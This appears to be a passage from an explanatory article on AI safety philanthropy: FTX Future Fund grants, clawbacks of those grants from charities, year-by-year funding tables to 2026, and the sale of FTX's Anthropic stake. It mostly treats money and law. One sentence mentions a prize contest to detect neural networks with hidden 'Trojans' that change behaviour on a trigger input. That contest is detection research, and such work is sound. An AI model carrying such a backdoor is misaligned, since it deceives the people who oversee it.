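AI accounted for 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money. The fund spent more on effective altruism ($34 million) and on preventing or recovering from pandemics and other catastrophes ($30 million). Regrantors put about a third of their money into AI, and the fund's own staff about 7%. So more than half of the AI money went to projects that outside regrantors chose and staff usually checked within three days.

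The largest AI grant the fund described was $5 million to Ought, a non-profit building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. Ought wanted to supervise AI systems by checking the steps of their reasoning instead of only their final answers, which people may be unable to judge when a system knows more than they do. The staff's single AI grant was also $5 million. These two grants made up half of the total, and the other 74 averaged about $135,000.

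Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5 million to work with students and collaborators on the theory of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The Federation of American Scientists received $1 million for three years of work on AI policy and skilled immigration. The fund offered up to $490,000 to ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer course in machine learning and safety for up to 100 students. It also offered AI Impacts up to $250,000 to repeat a well-known survey of when experts expect AI to outperform people.

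The smaller grants supported individuals and competitions. Andi Peng received $42,600 and Thomas Kwa $37,500 for research. A $50,000 grant paid for prizes in a contest to detect neural networks with hidden "Trojans", which change a network's behavior only when it receives a particular input. More than 20 university students, most of them interested in AI safety, received between $3,000 and $20,000 for a summer of research or study.

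The fund's AI category leaves out some money that helped the field. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and provided office space for people working on AI risk, received $2 million that the staff did not count as AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism received about $14 million, partly for student groups and conferences, where some future AI safety researchers first learned about the subject.

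The AI grants in the fund's public database add up to about $32 million from February to August 2022, which means that the fund awarded about $12 million in the two months or so after the June review. The estimate leaves out grants after 1 August because many of them had to go back to the estate. The estate also pursued grants from earlier in the year, so this cutoff is a poor guide to what the field kept. The database also changed over time. One reader noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, visible on 31 August, had later disappeared.

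The total for all causes is also uncertain. EA Forum gives around $100 million for the fund's whole life, which is less than the $132 million the staff gave for June alone. The staff's figure includes investments, such as $10 million in HelixNano, a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine, and may also include money that the fund had approved but not yet paid.

### The promises that failed

All five members of the team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues said they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that funded them. They expected the fund to break many of its commitments. They gave grantees an email address for questions, which they offered to answer in a personal capacity.

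Grantees who had acted on the fund's promises were hurt most when it failed to pay. Someone with a year's grant may have quit a job or moved to another city before the second payment was due, and a small organisation may have hired staff. In June the fund had expected to make $25 million of grants soon on top of the $132 million, so many people were probably in this position by November.

Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for help and recommended $753,162 to support individuals' career transitions. That would have supported 18 to 20 people if each needed about as much as Peng or Kwa had received. Open Philanthropy lists grants to organisations under the same programme separately, so the programme's total was larger. The $753,162 was for people who had to change their plans, and it didn't necessarily pay for the work they had expected FTX to fund.

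### Why a charity may have to repay money it has spent

In a clawback, a bankruptcy estate recovers money that the company paid out before the bankruptcy. American law allows this because a company that knows it is failing could otherwise pay its friends and leave nothing for everyone else.

If a payment in the 90 days before the filing left one creditor better off than the bankruptcy would have, the estate can usually recover it and share it among the creditors. FTX filed on 11 November 2022, so this period began on 13 August. A gift does not normally repay a debt, so this rule applies to a grant only if FTX was already bound to pay it, as it may have been under a signed grant agreement.

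The rules on fraudulent transfers were more dangerous for grantees. They reach back two years under federal law, and often four under state laws that an estate can also use. They apply when a company moves money to cheat its creditors. They also apply when an insolvent company gives money away without receiving anything of similar value, even if nobody intended any harm. In 1998 Congress protected many charitable gifts by individuals from this second kind of claim, but not gifts by companies.

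Recipients who acted in good faith can keep a payment to the extent that they gave the company something of value in return. This protects an electrician who wired FTX's office, but it protects a charity much less, because research that may benefit the world does not count as value given to FTX.

Suppose FTX signed an agreement with a charity in March 2022 and paid it $300,000 that month and another $100,000 in September. By November, when FTX filed for bankruptcy, the charity has spent $350,000 on salaries and computers. FTX made the September payment in the 90 days before it filed, and the estate may be able to recover it for that reason alone. The estate may also be able to recover both payments, because FTX made them in the two years before it filed, while insolvent, and got nothing of similar value in return. The charity may therefore owe $400,000 when it has only $50,000 left.

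The charity owes the full amount even if it no longer has the money, because a court can order it to return the value of what it received. Its employees are much safer because they gave their work in exchange for their salaries. Someone who received part of the money as a grant from the charity is less protected than an employee, unless a court decides that the grantee's promised work also counts as value.

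The law tells the estate what it may claim, but the cost of going to court affects what it will pursue. If the chance of winning is *q*, the grant is *A* and the legal cost is *C*, the estate expects to gain

*qA* − *C*.

Suppose the estate has a 90% chance of winning and a case costs $60,000. On average, suing over a $50,000 grant would lose the estate $15,000, while suing over a $1 million grant would gain it $840,000. The estate also can't collect $1 million from a charity that has only $100,000.

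### What the estate recovered

According to a passage by Cleary, the court's examiner, in *FTX Examiner Report*, the estate's lawyers pursued the largest charitable donations first and then smaller ones. They concluded that the smallest would probably cost more to recover than they were worth. Without suing anybody, the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits. The post that quotes this passage adds that many people with grants under $50,000 had nevertheless received letters demanding repayment. Letters cost the estate little to send, and some recipients will pay.

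The largest settlement in the effective altruism movement involved Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one in the United States and one in Britain. Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that the two had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. If the examiner's figure of $70 million for what the estate had collected from non-profits includes this payment, it made up more than a third of the total.

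Readers set out the terms of the court filing in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion started by Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone. The American charity repaid $22.54 million it had received in 2022, and the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. The Charity Commission reported that the British charity had returned $4,246,503. The two repayments add up to the sum that Effective Ventures announced.

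One reader thought that the American charity probably had no workable defence for the 2022 payments but a good one for those from 2018. The 2018 payments were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, and it would be much harder to prove that Alameda was insolvent when they were made. Repaying everything from 2022 in exchange for keeping everything from the other years was therefore a sensible bargain for both sides.

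Little of the American charity's money was meant directly for AI safety. Most of it was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, with $2.5 million for the Atlas Fellowship, which supported talented high-school students, and about $750,000 each for Giving What We Can and the Long-Term Future Fund. Donors to the Long-Term Future Fund had reason to worry that new gifts would go to FTX's creditors. Effective Ventures said they would not, because the creditors were being paid from what remained of FTX's own gifts and by a donor who had agreed to this use. Habryka guessed that the donor was Open Philanthropy. If he was right, money that could have funded new charitable work went to FTX's creditors.

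Effective Ventures also decided to break up, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can were to become separate legal entities. One reason was that a claim against the parent charity had put every project under it at risk, including those that had never received money from FTX.

The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that does theoretical work on alignment, decided to return its $1.25 million FTX grant before anyone could require it to. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), the centre said that the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set the money aside until it could see how to return it responsibly. It said the decision was easy because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy separately gave it $1.25 million over two years. In 2024 the centre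 reported that it had returned the FTX money, minus its legal and administrative expenses.

The centre had said it might change its mind if the customers unexpectedly got all their money back. Sullivan & Cromwell, the estate's law firm, says the plan a judge approved in October 2024 returned substantially more than 100% of what bankruptcy law normally gives creditors. But bankruptcy law valued customers' holdings at November 2022 prices, so a customer with one bitcoin had a claim of about $16,900. A payment of 120% would come to roughly $20,300, while a bitcoin cost more than $60,000 when the judge approved the plan. Customers who held cryptocurrency could fairly say they had lost most of what they owned, so the centre's original argument still holds.

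The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers working on existential risk, also reached a settlement and announced that it had returned all its FTX funds. Outside AI safety, the news organisation ProPublica (2022) promised in December 2022 to return its $1.6 million, but reached an agreement with the estate only in November 2023, after it became clear which entities should have the money. Stanford University also agreed to return its gifts, which according to Fortune (2023) came to about $5.5 million, largely for work on pandemics. Charities willing to repay at once still had good reason to wait, because if they paid the wrong party, they could have owed the same money again.

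The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind ML Safety Scholars, received more than any AI grantee that the Future Fund described in June 2022. In October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court for permission to demand records about $6.5 million that FTX had paid the centre between May and September 2022. The estate would still have had to sue or settle to recover the money.

The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that grantees the estate had not sued by November 2024 should be safe unless they had signed an agreement extending the deadline. A demand letter did not extend it. Because of the deadline, the estate filed more than thirty suits within a few days that month. White noted that several were against political committees and non-profits.

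In July 2025 the FTX estate agreed to drop six cases over about $28.75 million in political donations (Wittenberg, 2025, *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11*). Manifund's case over its $500,000 grant was still open in September 2026, almost four years after FTX collapsed.

### What grantees lost

Lightcone had the hardest time of the AI safety grantees whose finances are public. By its own account, it received about $4 million from FTX over 2022 and by the time of the collapse had spent almost all of it on its offices, LessWrong and a related forum for alignment research. It offered the estate a large fraction of its remaining assets and cash, more than it had left of FTX's money. The estate rejected the offer without proposing another figure and sued. Critics pointed to the estate's claim that Lightcone had ignored several attempts to contact it. Lightcone ran out of money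 early in 2023 and stayed in debt until around the third quarter. Open Philanthropy refused its request for money to return to FTX's creditors.

Habryka had doubts about Bankman-Fried before he took the money. In the discussion under the letter from Beckstead and colleagues, he said he had warned many people that Bankman-Fried had a reputation for dishonesty, although nobody he spoke to expected fraud on this scale. He took the grant partly because it left better funders with more to give elsewhere, and partly because he expected more independence. But he borrowed from another funder to buy a property, because a loan from FTX would have tied Lightcone to it for longer. He reasoned as if a grant carried no further obligations, which is usually true but was badly wrong in this case.

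Another reader suggested that organisations publish their reservations about a donor when they accept a grant, so that taking the money doesn't look like an endorsement. That might have warned others about Bankman-Fried, but it would not have protected the organisations' budgets, and a lawyer for the estate could have used the statements to argue that the organisations had not acted in good faith.

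For individual grantees, the uncertainty often lasted longer than the grant. Someone who had spent a $40,000 grant on rent and food while studying AI safety could get a letter asking for all of it, and would have to decide whether to pay, hire a lawyer or wait. After the deadline passed, a grantee in New Zealand said courts there might allow six years for a claim, which left some doubt until that period ended. The grantee thought the estate was unlikely to hire New Zealand lawyers over a small sum and had decided not to worry.

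Another small grantee had also expected the estate not to pursue the money, since recovering it would hardly have been worth the effort. After the deadline passed, the grantee gave the whole grant away, dividing it between GiveWell's fund for its top charities and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in poverty.

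## AI safety grants year by year

FTX supplied a little under a third of the AI safety grants on record for 2022, so its collapse left gaps that no single donor filled the following year. But by 2025 other donors were giving more than five times the 2022 total. Most of the increase came from Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Salaried traders have probably supplied no more than about 4% of the money in any year since 2022.

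### Adding up the grants

Nobody keeps official accounts for the field, so a yearly table has to combine several people's counts. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* totals the field's spending for each year to 2017. 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, and a January 2025 count of published grants comes to $111.2 million for 2024. The best source for 2025 and 2026 is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list of funders. The figures below come from its 1 November edition.

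Manifund also runs a public database of grants called Trace. *Announcing Trace* invites people to send missing data to "Carol", Caroline Ellison's pseudonym. Readers wary of her involvement can check most of the Bulletin's figures against the sources in its footnotes, which also mark the guesses.

Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, grouped by the fortune they came from. A dash means there is no separate figure.

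| Year | Facebook | Tallinn (Skype, cryptocurrency) | FTX | Small funds | AI companies | Other or unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | – | – | – | – | – | under 3.3 |
| 2015 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 3.3 |
| 2016 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 6.6 |
| 2017 | 48 | – | – | – | – | – | 10.5 |
| 2018 | 48 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 48 | 8 | – | – | – | – | 40 |
| 2020 | 48 | 8 | – | – | – | – | – |
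| 2021 | 48 | 8 | – | – | – | 20 | – |
| 2022 | 48 | 18 | 32 | 4 | – | – | 102 |
| 2023 | 46 | 30 | 0 | 4 | – | – | 80 |
| 2024 | 64 | 13 | 0 | 6 | 13 | 16 | 111 |
| 2025 | 409 | 35 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 115 | 566 |
| 2026 (expected) | 1,029 | 35 | 0 | 12 | 250 | 526 | 1,852 |

The Facebook column shows money from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, nearly all of it given through Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy gave AI safety about $336 million from 2017 to 2023, including $46 million in 2023, which leaves an average of $48 million a year for 2017 to 2022. Jaan Tallinn's figures for 2019 to 2021 are also an average. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) puts its grants to date at about $216 million, and subtracting the later years leaves roughly $25 million for those three years.

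"Small funds" means the Long-Term Future Fund, its successor and Manifund. Gifts from salaried donors are easiest to see in these funds, though other money is mixed in. The 2024 figures for AI companies cover OpenAI's grants to outside researchers and a fund that several companies set up together. Rows may not add up because of rounding.

### Why the rows don't join up

In the 2017 row, one couple gives more than four times what the whole field spent, but the two columns measure different things. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple's foundation gave OpenAI's non-profit $30 million that year, with payments spread over three years. A record of grants lists all $30 million under 2017, a record of payments lists $10 million in each year, and a record of spending includes only what researchers had used. Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit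 concerned with AI risk, was likewise three times the field's spending in 2015.

The same problem affects the latest figures. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) puts the grant to the non-profit Redwood Research at $36 million, while Manifund puts it at more than $70 million over two years. The figures agree if Stan's covers a single year, but a table that records the larger one in 2026 will show a rise that year and a drop in 2027 while Redwood's budget stays level.

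Early counts also tend to be too low because funders publish grants late and then backdate them. Adding seven old grants more than doubled the Long-Term Future Fund's recorded total for 2026 in two weeks, from $0.3 million to $0.69 million. The $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy in 2024 comes from a count that January, which probably missed part of that year's giving, so some of the jump to $409 million in 2025 is due to late reporting.

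Part of the jump also comes from a wider definition. Manifund's $409 million combines Coefficient Giving's fund for AI ($324.3 million) with its fund for global catastrophic risks in general ($85 million). The $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has set aside for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. For SFF in 2024, by contrast, the main round understates the year's total. That round came to $19.86 million, of which about $13.2 million went to AI, but SFF's website gives $41 million for the year.

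The table also leaves out AI companies' own safety teams. One estimate put spending on four of them in 2023 at $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, which would add 40% to that year's total. The table includes government funding only in 2024, when the US National Science Foundation gave about $10 million. Open Philanthropy funded a quarter of the foundation's two-year programme.

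Funders often give money to one another, so the totals count some dollars twice. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety. BlueDot now makes grants of its own, and both organisations appear in the Bulletin. Even if every dollar from BlueDot, Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund's successor and a new pooled scheme called Lightcone Commons had already appeared under another funder, the overlap would be only $68 million, or less than 4% of the 2026 column. Double counting matters much more for a small fund such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

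The 2026 figures are mostly forecasts, and one has already fallen. Longview Philanthropy reported that the money it had directed to AI risk since 2018 rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) doubled this half-year rise to predict about $350 million for 2026. By November the estimate was $200 million, based on an old hiring page that Longview has since removed.

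The five funders that appear in both a forecast for 2024 and the later count were expected to give $137 million and gave $95.8 million, or 70%. If 2026 falls short by the same proportion, the total will be about $1.3 billion, still more than double 2025. Coefficient Giving had published or named about $527 million of its $1 billion by 1 November.

### The plenty of 2021 and 2022

Share and cryptocurrency prices drove the good years for grants. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, this had happened on a smaller scale in 2017, when people who had got rich from cryptocurrency gave money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency holder gave MIRI $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, gave it $4 million.

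The largest gift of that year, cryptocurrency with a market value of $665 million given to the Future of Life Institute, hardly shows up in any series. Nobody could have sold that much at that price, and by one guess the realistic proceeds would have been $300 million. The institute has since given it away slowly, with grants of $7.08 million for 2025.

FTX's Future Fund began paying out in 2022. Its AI grants from February to August add up to about $32 million, or 31% of the $102 million from the four sources in the table. The uncertainty is mostly in the other funders' figures. According to a July 2023 estimate, the main funders would give 30% less that year than in 2022. If that was right, the $80 million they gave in 2023 implies a 2022 total of $115 million and an FTX share of 28%. If only the $20 million that the Future Fund had reported by June is counted, the share is about 22%. On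 any of these counts, FTX was second to Open Philanthropy. FTX's estate later recovered some of the money.

The promise of FTX's money affected the field more than the grants did. A funding bar is the expected value a proposal must reach before a funder will pay for it, and funders set it by asking what else the money could do, now or later. Suppose, as before, that each doubling of a field's money does the same amount of good. The value of the last dollar is then proportional to

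1 ÷ *M*,

where *M* is the money the field expects to have. If *M* falls from $300 million a year to $200 million, the bar rises by half, and a proposal that only just passed must now be 50% better. The bar moves as soon as expectations change, even if no payment has changed yet. In early 2022 the Future Fund was talking of up to $1 billion a year, so other funders had reason to accept weaker proposals. When FTX failed, the movement lost several hundred million dollars a year that it had been counting on, most of which had never existed as grants.

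### The gap of 2023

The recorded total fell by about a fifth in 2023. Open Philanthropy's AI grants stayed about level, and Tallinn's rose from roughly $18 million to $30 million, an increase that replaced about a third of the lost FTX funding. Small funds that relied on larger ones were the worst affected.

In September 2023 Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager at EA Funds, reported that over the next six months its Long-Term Future Fund would be short by $450,000 a month and its Infrastructure Fund, which supports organisations that build up the effective altruism movement, by $550,000 a month. The Long-Term Future Fund granted $6.67 million in 2023, about $556,000 a month, so its expected shortfall was about four-fifths of its average monthly grants.

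The collapse of FTX only partly caused the two funds' funding gaps. EA Funds and Open Philanthropy had decided to become more independent of each other, and the two Open Philanthropy employees who chaired the funds were stepping down. Open Philanthropy also stopped paying the funds directly and instead offered to match other people's donations until early 2024, up to $3.5 million for each fund. That was enough to cover either gap, but only if other donors gave first, and the collapse of FTX had just given them a reason to be careful.

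Five new grantmakers appeared that year, and four of them committed $8.5 million to $9.7 million between them. Some of that money came from Tallinn. One of the five, Lightspeed Grants, received about 600 applications for its $5 million. The researcher John Wentworth wrote in July that AI alignment grantmakers, after years of having too few good projects to fund, now mostly lacked money.

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, had money but too few grantmakers. In September, Ajeya Cotra was its only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety, and she wrote that all its AI teams were badly understaffed. The small funds had people to read applications but lacked money.

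In 2023, a trader could have made a good case for either donating or changing jobs. The Long-Term Future Fund needed a few million dollars, which one partner at a successful trading firm could have given, and Open Philanthropy needed people with good judgement about uncertain bets.

### The higher bar of 2024

Total grants grew again in 2024, but much of the field did not benefit. Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy directs, stopped supporting several kinds of work. It had never been able to fund some others, because foundations can't contribute to political campaigns and many think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear influenced by an American funder. Open Philanthropy also judged most research on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would behave, to be below its bar for funding.

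One of the people who recommended grants for SFF in 2024 estimated that organisations in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. In his view they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as everyone else. These two guesses can be checked against each other. Suppose again that each doubling of money does the same amount of good. Suppose also that the excluded groups received the whole of that quarter and that, with an equal bar for everyone, they would have received a proportion *s*. Their bar is then

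3*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

times as high as the bar for the others. It is 1.5 times as high if *s* is a third, and three times as high if *s* is a half. The estimate therefore makes sense only to somebody who thinks that the excluded groups deserved between a third and half of all the money. Open Philanthropy's staff evidently disagreed about some of them, and for those groups the higher bar was simply the largest funder's opinion of their work.

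SFF responded by allocating over $19 million, more than the $5 million to $15 million it had planned. It also published a list of the organisations that would have received more if it had had another $5 million or $10 million. Lightcone was among those still short of money. It had spent its FTX grant and then had to deal with the estate's claim.

Publishing the list was useful because a donor with $50,000 could see what the next dollar would fund, though the recommenders had put less effort into the grants at that margin. An account of these gaps persuaded one holder of OpenAI shares to sell $200,000 more than he had intended so that he could donate quickly.

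### The growth of 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving accounts for most of the growth since 2024. It says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, several times as much as in any earlier year. It has also dealt with its shortage of staff, and 43 of the 119 people who work on its grants are now on teams that focus on AI.

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced $160 million for an organisation called Resolution. This is more than all recorded AI safety grants for 2024, and more than four times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in nine years.

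Moskovitz and Tuna are also giving faster because they expect other donors to follow. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) explains that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures expect large increases in philanthropic funding over the coming years. They want to fund today's best opportunities and prepare projects that later donors can expand. His announcement concerns global health, but he describes the couple's giving as a whole. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told the news site Semafor that AI fortunes would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares.

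In terms of the bar, *M* has risen because people expect it to rise. The reasoning is sound, but people reasoned the same way in early 2022, when the expected money was FTX's. This time, Moskovitz and Tuna are spending wealth they already have, and OpenAI and Anthropic have real revenue. Even so, a fall in AI companies' share prices would raise the bar again, probably just after many new organisations had hired staff.

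This expansion has not so far come at the expense of the poor. Reid announced that the couple will give $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, as much as to all catastrophic risks together, and $3.5 billion more over the next two years. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) does describe a squeeze on global health to pay for AI and other long-term causes, based on rough estimates for that year.

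The OpenAI Foundation is the one large newcomer. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake that Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) values at about $130 billion. In 2024 the foundation gave away about $7.6 million in total, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling very capable systems. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which also covers biological threats and the effects of AI on young people. By November it had not published a list of them. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for the year is a guess based on that statement and is the most doubtful large figure in the table.

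SFF's funding also grew in 2026, because Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder. SFF's main round recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, more than twice the top of its estimate. Tallinn paid for $34.10 million, almost exactly his total for 2025, and Moskovitz paid for the other $29.03 million.

Small projects have gained less than these totals suggest. In the summer of 2026 a new programme called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and it divided $1 million from one donor among 33 projects. Some of the applications were surely weak, since anyone could apply. But endorsed projects went unfunded while there was a billion-dollar budget elsewhere, so the difficulty is in getting money from large funders to people they have never heard of.

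### How much depends on one couple

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been the largest funder in every year since 2017. Its share depends on what else the total includes, so the table below gives a second reasonable count for each year.

| Year | Share of the total above | Share on another count | What the other count changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 47% | 42% | Uses the higher total of $115 million |
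| 2023 | 57% | 41% | Adds AI companies' own safety teams |
| 2024 | 57% | 72% | Leaves out governments and AI companies |
| 2025 | 72% | 67% | Leaves out its general catastrophic risk fund |
| 2026 (expected) | 54% | 56% | Adds Moskovitz's money in SFF |

The figures for the years before 2022 are too rough to calculate Open Philanthropy's percentage share, though it clearly supplied most of the $40 million in 2019. FTX briefly made the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy. If the Future Fund had survived and met its targets, the field would have had two main donors of similar size, both with fortunes that rose and fell with technology and cryptocurrency prices.

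Individual organisations can depend more on Good Ventures than the field as a whole does. Good Ventures often provides 80% of the budget of the organisations it supports. An organisation that lost such a grant would have to multiply its other income by five to stay the same size. The changes of 2024 showed that organisations can lose grants without the donor going bankrupt.

Moskovitz and Tuna can afford to continue. Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and their foundation's assets at about $10 billion, after gifts of more than $4 billion. They plan to give at least $2 billion in 2026, around a tenth of what they have, and say they want to give away the vast majority of it.

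They have also tried to reduce conflicts of interest, moving their stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that when it invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its grants on AI policy can't raise the value of its own holdings. This addresses the worry about profit but not the risk that one group of staff misjudges a whole line of research.

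A few new schemes spread funding decisions among more people, even when the money comes from the same donors. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, has fifteen part-time evaluators and expects its first round to total about $45 million. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. It planned to raise about $100 million in 2026, which would be the clearest move away from dependence on one couple.

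### Where salaried traders come in

Traders' donations are mostly counted in the "small funds" column, which doesn't show them separately. About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 came directly from donors. The fund was giving $5 million to $6 million a year, roughly two-thirds of it to AI safety, so individuals of every profession supplied something like $2 million of AI grants through it. Members of Giving What We Can gave $22.7 million to all causes in 2021, of which perhaps $1 million went to AI safety. The estimate from the surveys, a little under $3 million a year from traders to all long-term causes, is of the same order of magnitude as these AI safety figures.

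These figures overlap, and they leave out some traders who give directly to research groups. Even so, the $3 million from traders is only about 3% of the 2022 total, 4% of the 2023 total, 0.5% of the 2025 total and less than 0.2% of what funders expect to give in 2026.

Their money mattered most where the large funders were absent. In 2023, $3 million would have covered the Long-Term Future Fund's six-month funding gap with a little left over. Spread across the whole field, it would have replaced about a tenth of what FTX had supplied.

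That fund has since become less useful to them. Its grants fell from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025, just as the rest of the field grew fastest. The managers blamed its closure partly on the difficulty of making grants to individuals and to policy work inside a larger institution. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, had published no grants by November 2026, nearly three months after it opened.

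Other funds now accept outside money, usually with a minimum. Lightcone Commons asks that donors have a realistic chance of giving at least $50,000 in a round. Longview's private funds start at $100,000 a year, Coefficient Giving looks for partners who give more than $250,000, and Longview's full advisory service is for those who give at least $1 million. A trader who donates $500,000 a year could use any of these except the full advisory service, but the typical survey respondent who earns to give could use none of them.

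On Manifund, donors can support a project directly or give money to a regrantor. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* records 331 grants by 22 regrantors, totaling $5.1 million, or about $15,000 each on average. A donor on an ordinary professional salary can pay for a whole project of that size.

### Macroscopic and the funds run by people from finance

Of the large funders, Macroscopic has the source of money that is hardest to identify. This Swiss non-profit gave about $30 million in 2025 and planned to give up to $100 million in 2026, though some of that goes to animal welfare and to defending democracy. Ruairí Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz founded it in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and it later took the name Polaris Ventures. It doesn't seek donations, so it must be drawing on wealth it already has. Manifund mentions that Macroscopic invests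 for profit but doesn't say who endowed it.

Under its first name, the funder was among the investors when Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021, so part of its present wealth may be in AI company shares. That doesn't explain where it got the money to invest, so its grants stay in the table's "other or unclear" column. Counting all of them under AI companies would raise that group's expected share of the 2026 total from 13% to 19%.

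People from finance now also run AI safety funds. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023. It pools money from several donors and tries to fill urgent gaps quickly. By its own account, it has raised more than $30 million and made more than 150 grants since September 2023, with about one full-time staff member.

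The fund's yearly totals are mostly guesses. Its public account on Manifund shows $4.52 million across 45 grants in 2025 and the first ten months of 2026. Trace estimates that it gave $40 million over those two years, while the Bulletin expects $40 million in 2026 alone, based on private communications. Trace's estimate for the fund's whole history is $47 million, which is possible only if it has raised well over the $30 million it mentions. Manifund (2026) describes such aggregates as best guesses for funders that don't report their donations.

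Jan Beckers, a German technology investor who founded the fund manager BIT Capital, committed €50 million in September 2026 through the foundation he started with his sister Lisa. The money is meant to last three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. Their fund supports individuals and young organisations, and aims to reply to a three-page proposal within 21 days.

Neither man is strictly earning to give, since there is no sign that Zhang or Beckers chose finance in order to donate. Zhang mainly contributes his judgement about other people's money, and Beckers gives as the owner of a business. A $500,000 donation from a salaried trader would be 5% of what Beckers's fund expects to give in a year and 0.05% of Coefficient Giving's budget for catastrophic risks.

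## Anthropic shares: FTX's sold stake and the donations expected after the 2026 listing

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. Bankman-Fried had used FTX customers' money to buy a stake, which the bankruptcy estate sold in 2024 for a small fraction of its value at the listing. The share price also affects how much Anthropic's founders and staff will give away under their pledges. They have promised far more than AI safety has received from all donors so far, but most of the money has no named recipient yet.

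### What happened to FTX's stake

Bankman-Fried and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both worried about the risks of powerful AI, and mutual acquaintances introduced them soon after Amodei left OpenAI. Grigera Naón, citing *The New York Times*, dates the FTX group's investment to late 2021 and puts it at $500 million for 13.5% of Anthropic, which implies a value of about $3.7 billion for the company. The percentage shrank as Anthropic issued new shares to other investors, but the FTX group still held about 44.5 million shares when it collapsed.

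The FTX estate sold its Anthropic shares in two rounds in 2024, at about $30 a share, and collected about $1.34 billion, 2.7 times what Alameda had paid. The money went toward paying FTX's creditors, most of them customers. Charities received none of it, and the estate was still trying to recover FTX's grants from some of them that year.

Anthropic has since split each share into ten, so somebody who paid $30 in 2024 in effect paid $3 for each of today's shares. At the listing price the stake would have been worth

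44.5 million × 10 × $83 ≈ $37 billion,

about 28 times what the buyers paid. The price has moved a lot since. According to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, the shares opened at $111.50, closed their first day at $97.17 and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November, when the stake would have been worth $39 billion.

Bankman-Fried has criticised the administrators for selling. With hindsight the sale was very expensive, since $37 billion is more than three times the $11 billion of losses that Judge Kaplan counted. But the administrators held the shares on behalf of customers who had already waited more than a year for their deposits, and Anthropic was a young company with much bigger rivals. Keeping the stake would have meant betting the customers' money on one company a second time. Any gains would have gone to creditors and perhaps to FTX's investors. The charities that Bankman-Fried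 meant to support would have been paid last, if at all.

### How much Jane Street gained

Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's first employer, bought some of the shares and so profited from his downfall, a coincidence that has led to exaggerated figures. Grigera Naón writes that the firm spent the whole $1.34 billion, and one version of her headline puts its windfall at $35 billion. But her article also names other buyers, including the Ford Foundation and an investment vehicle linked to Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund.

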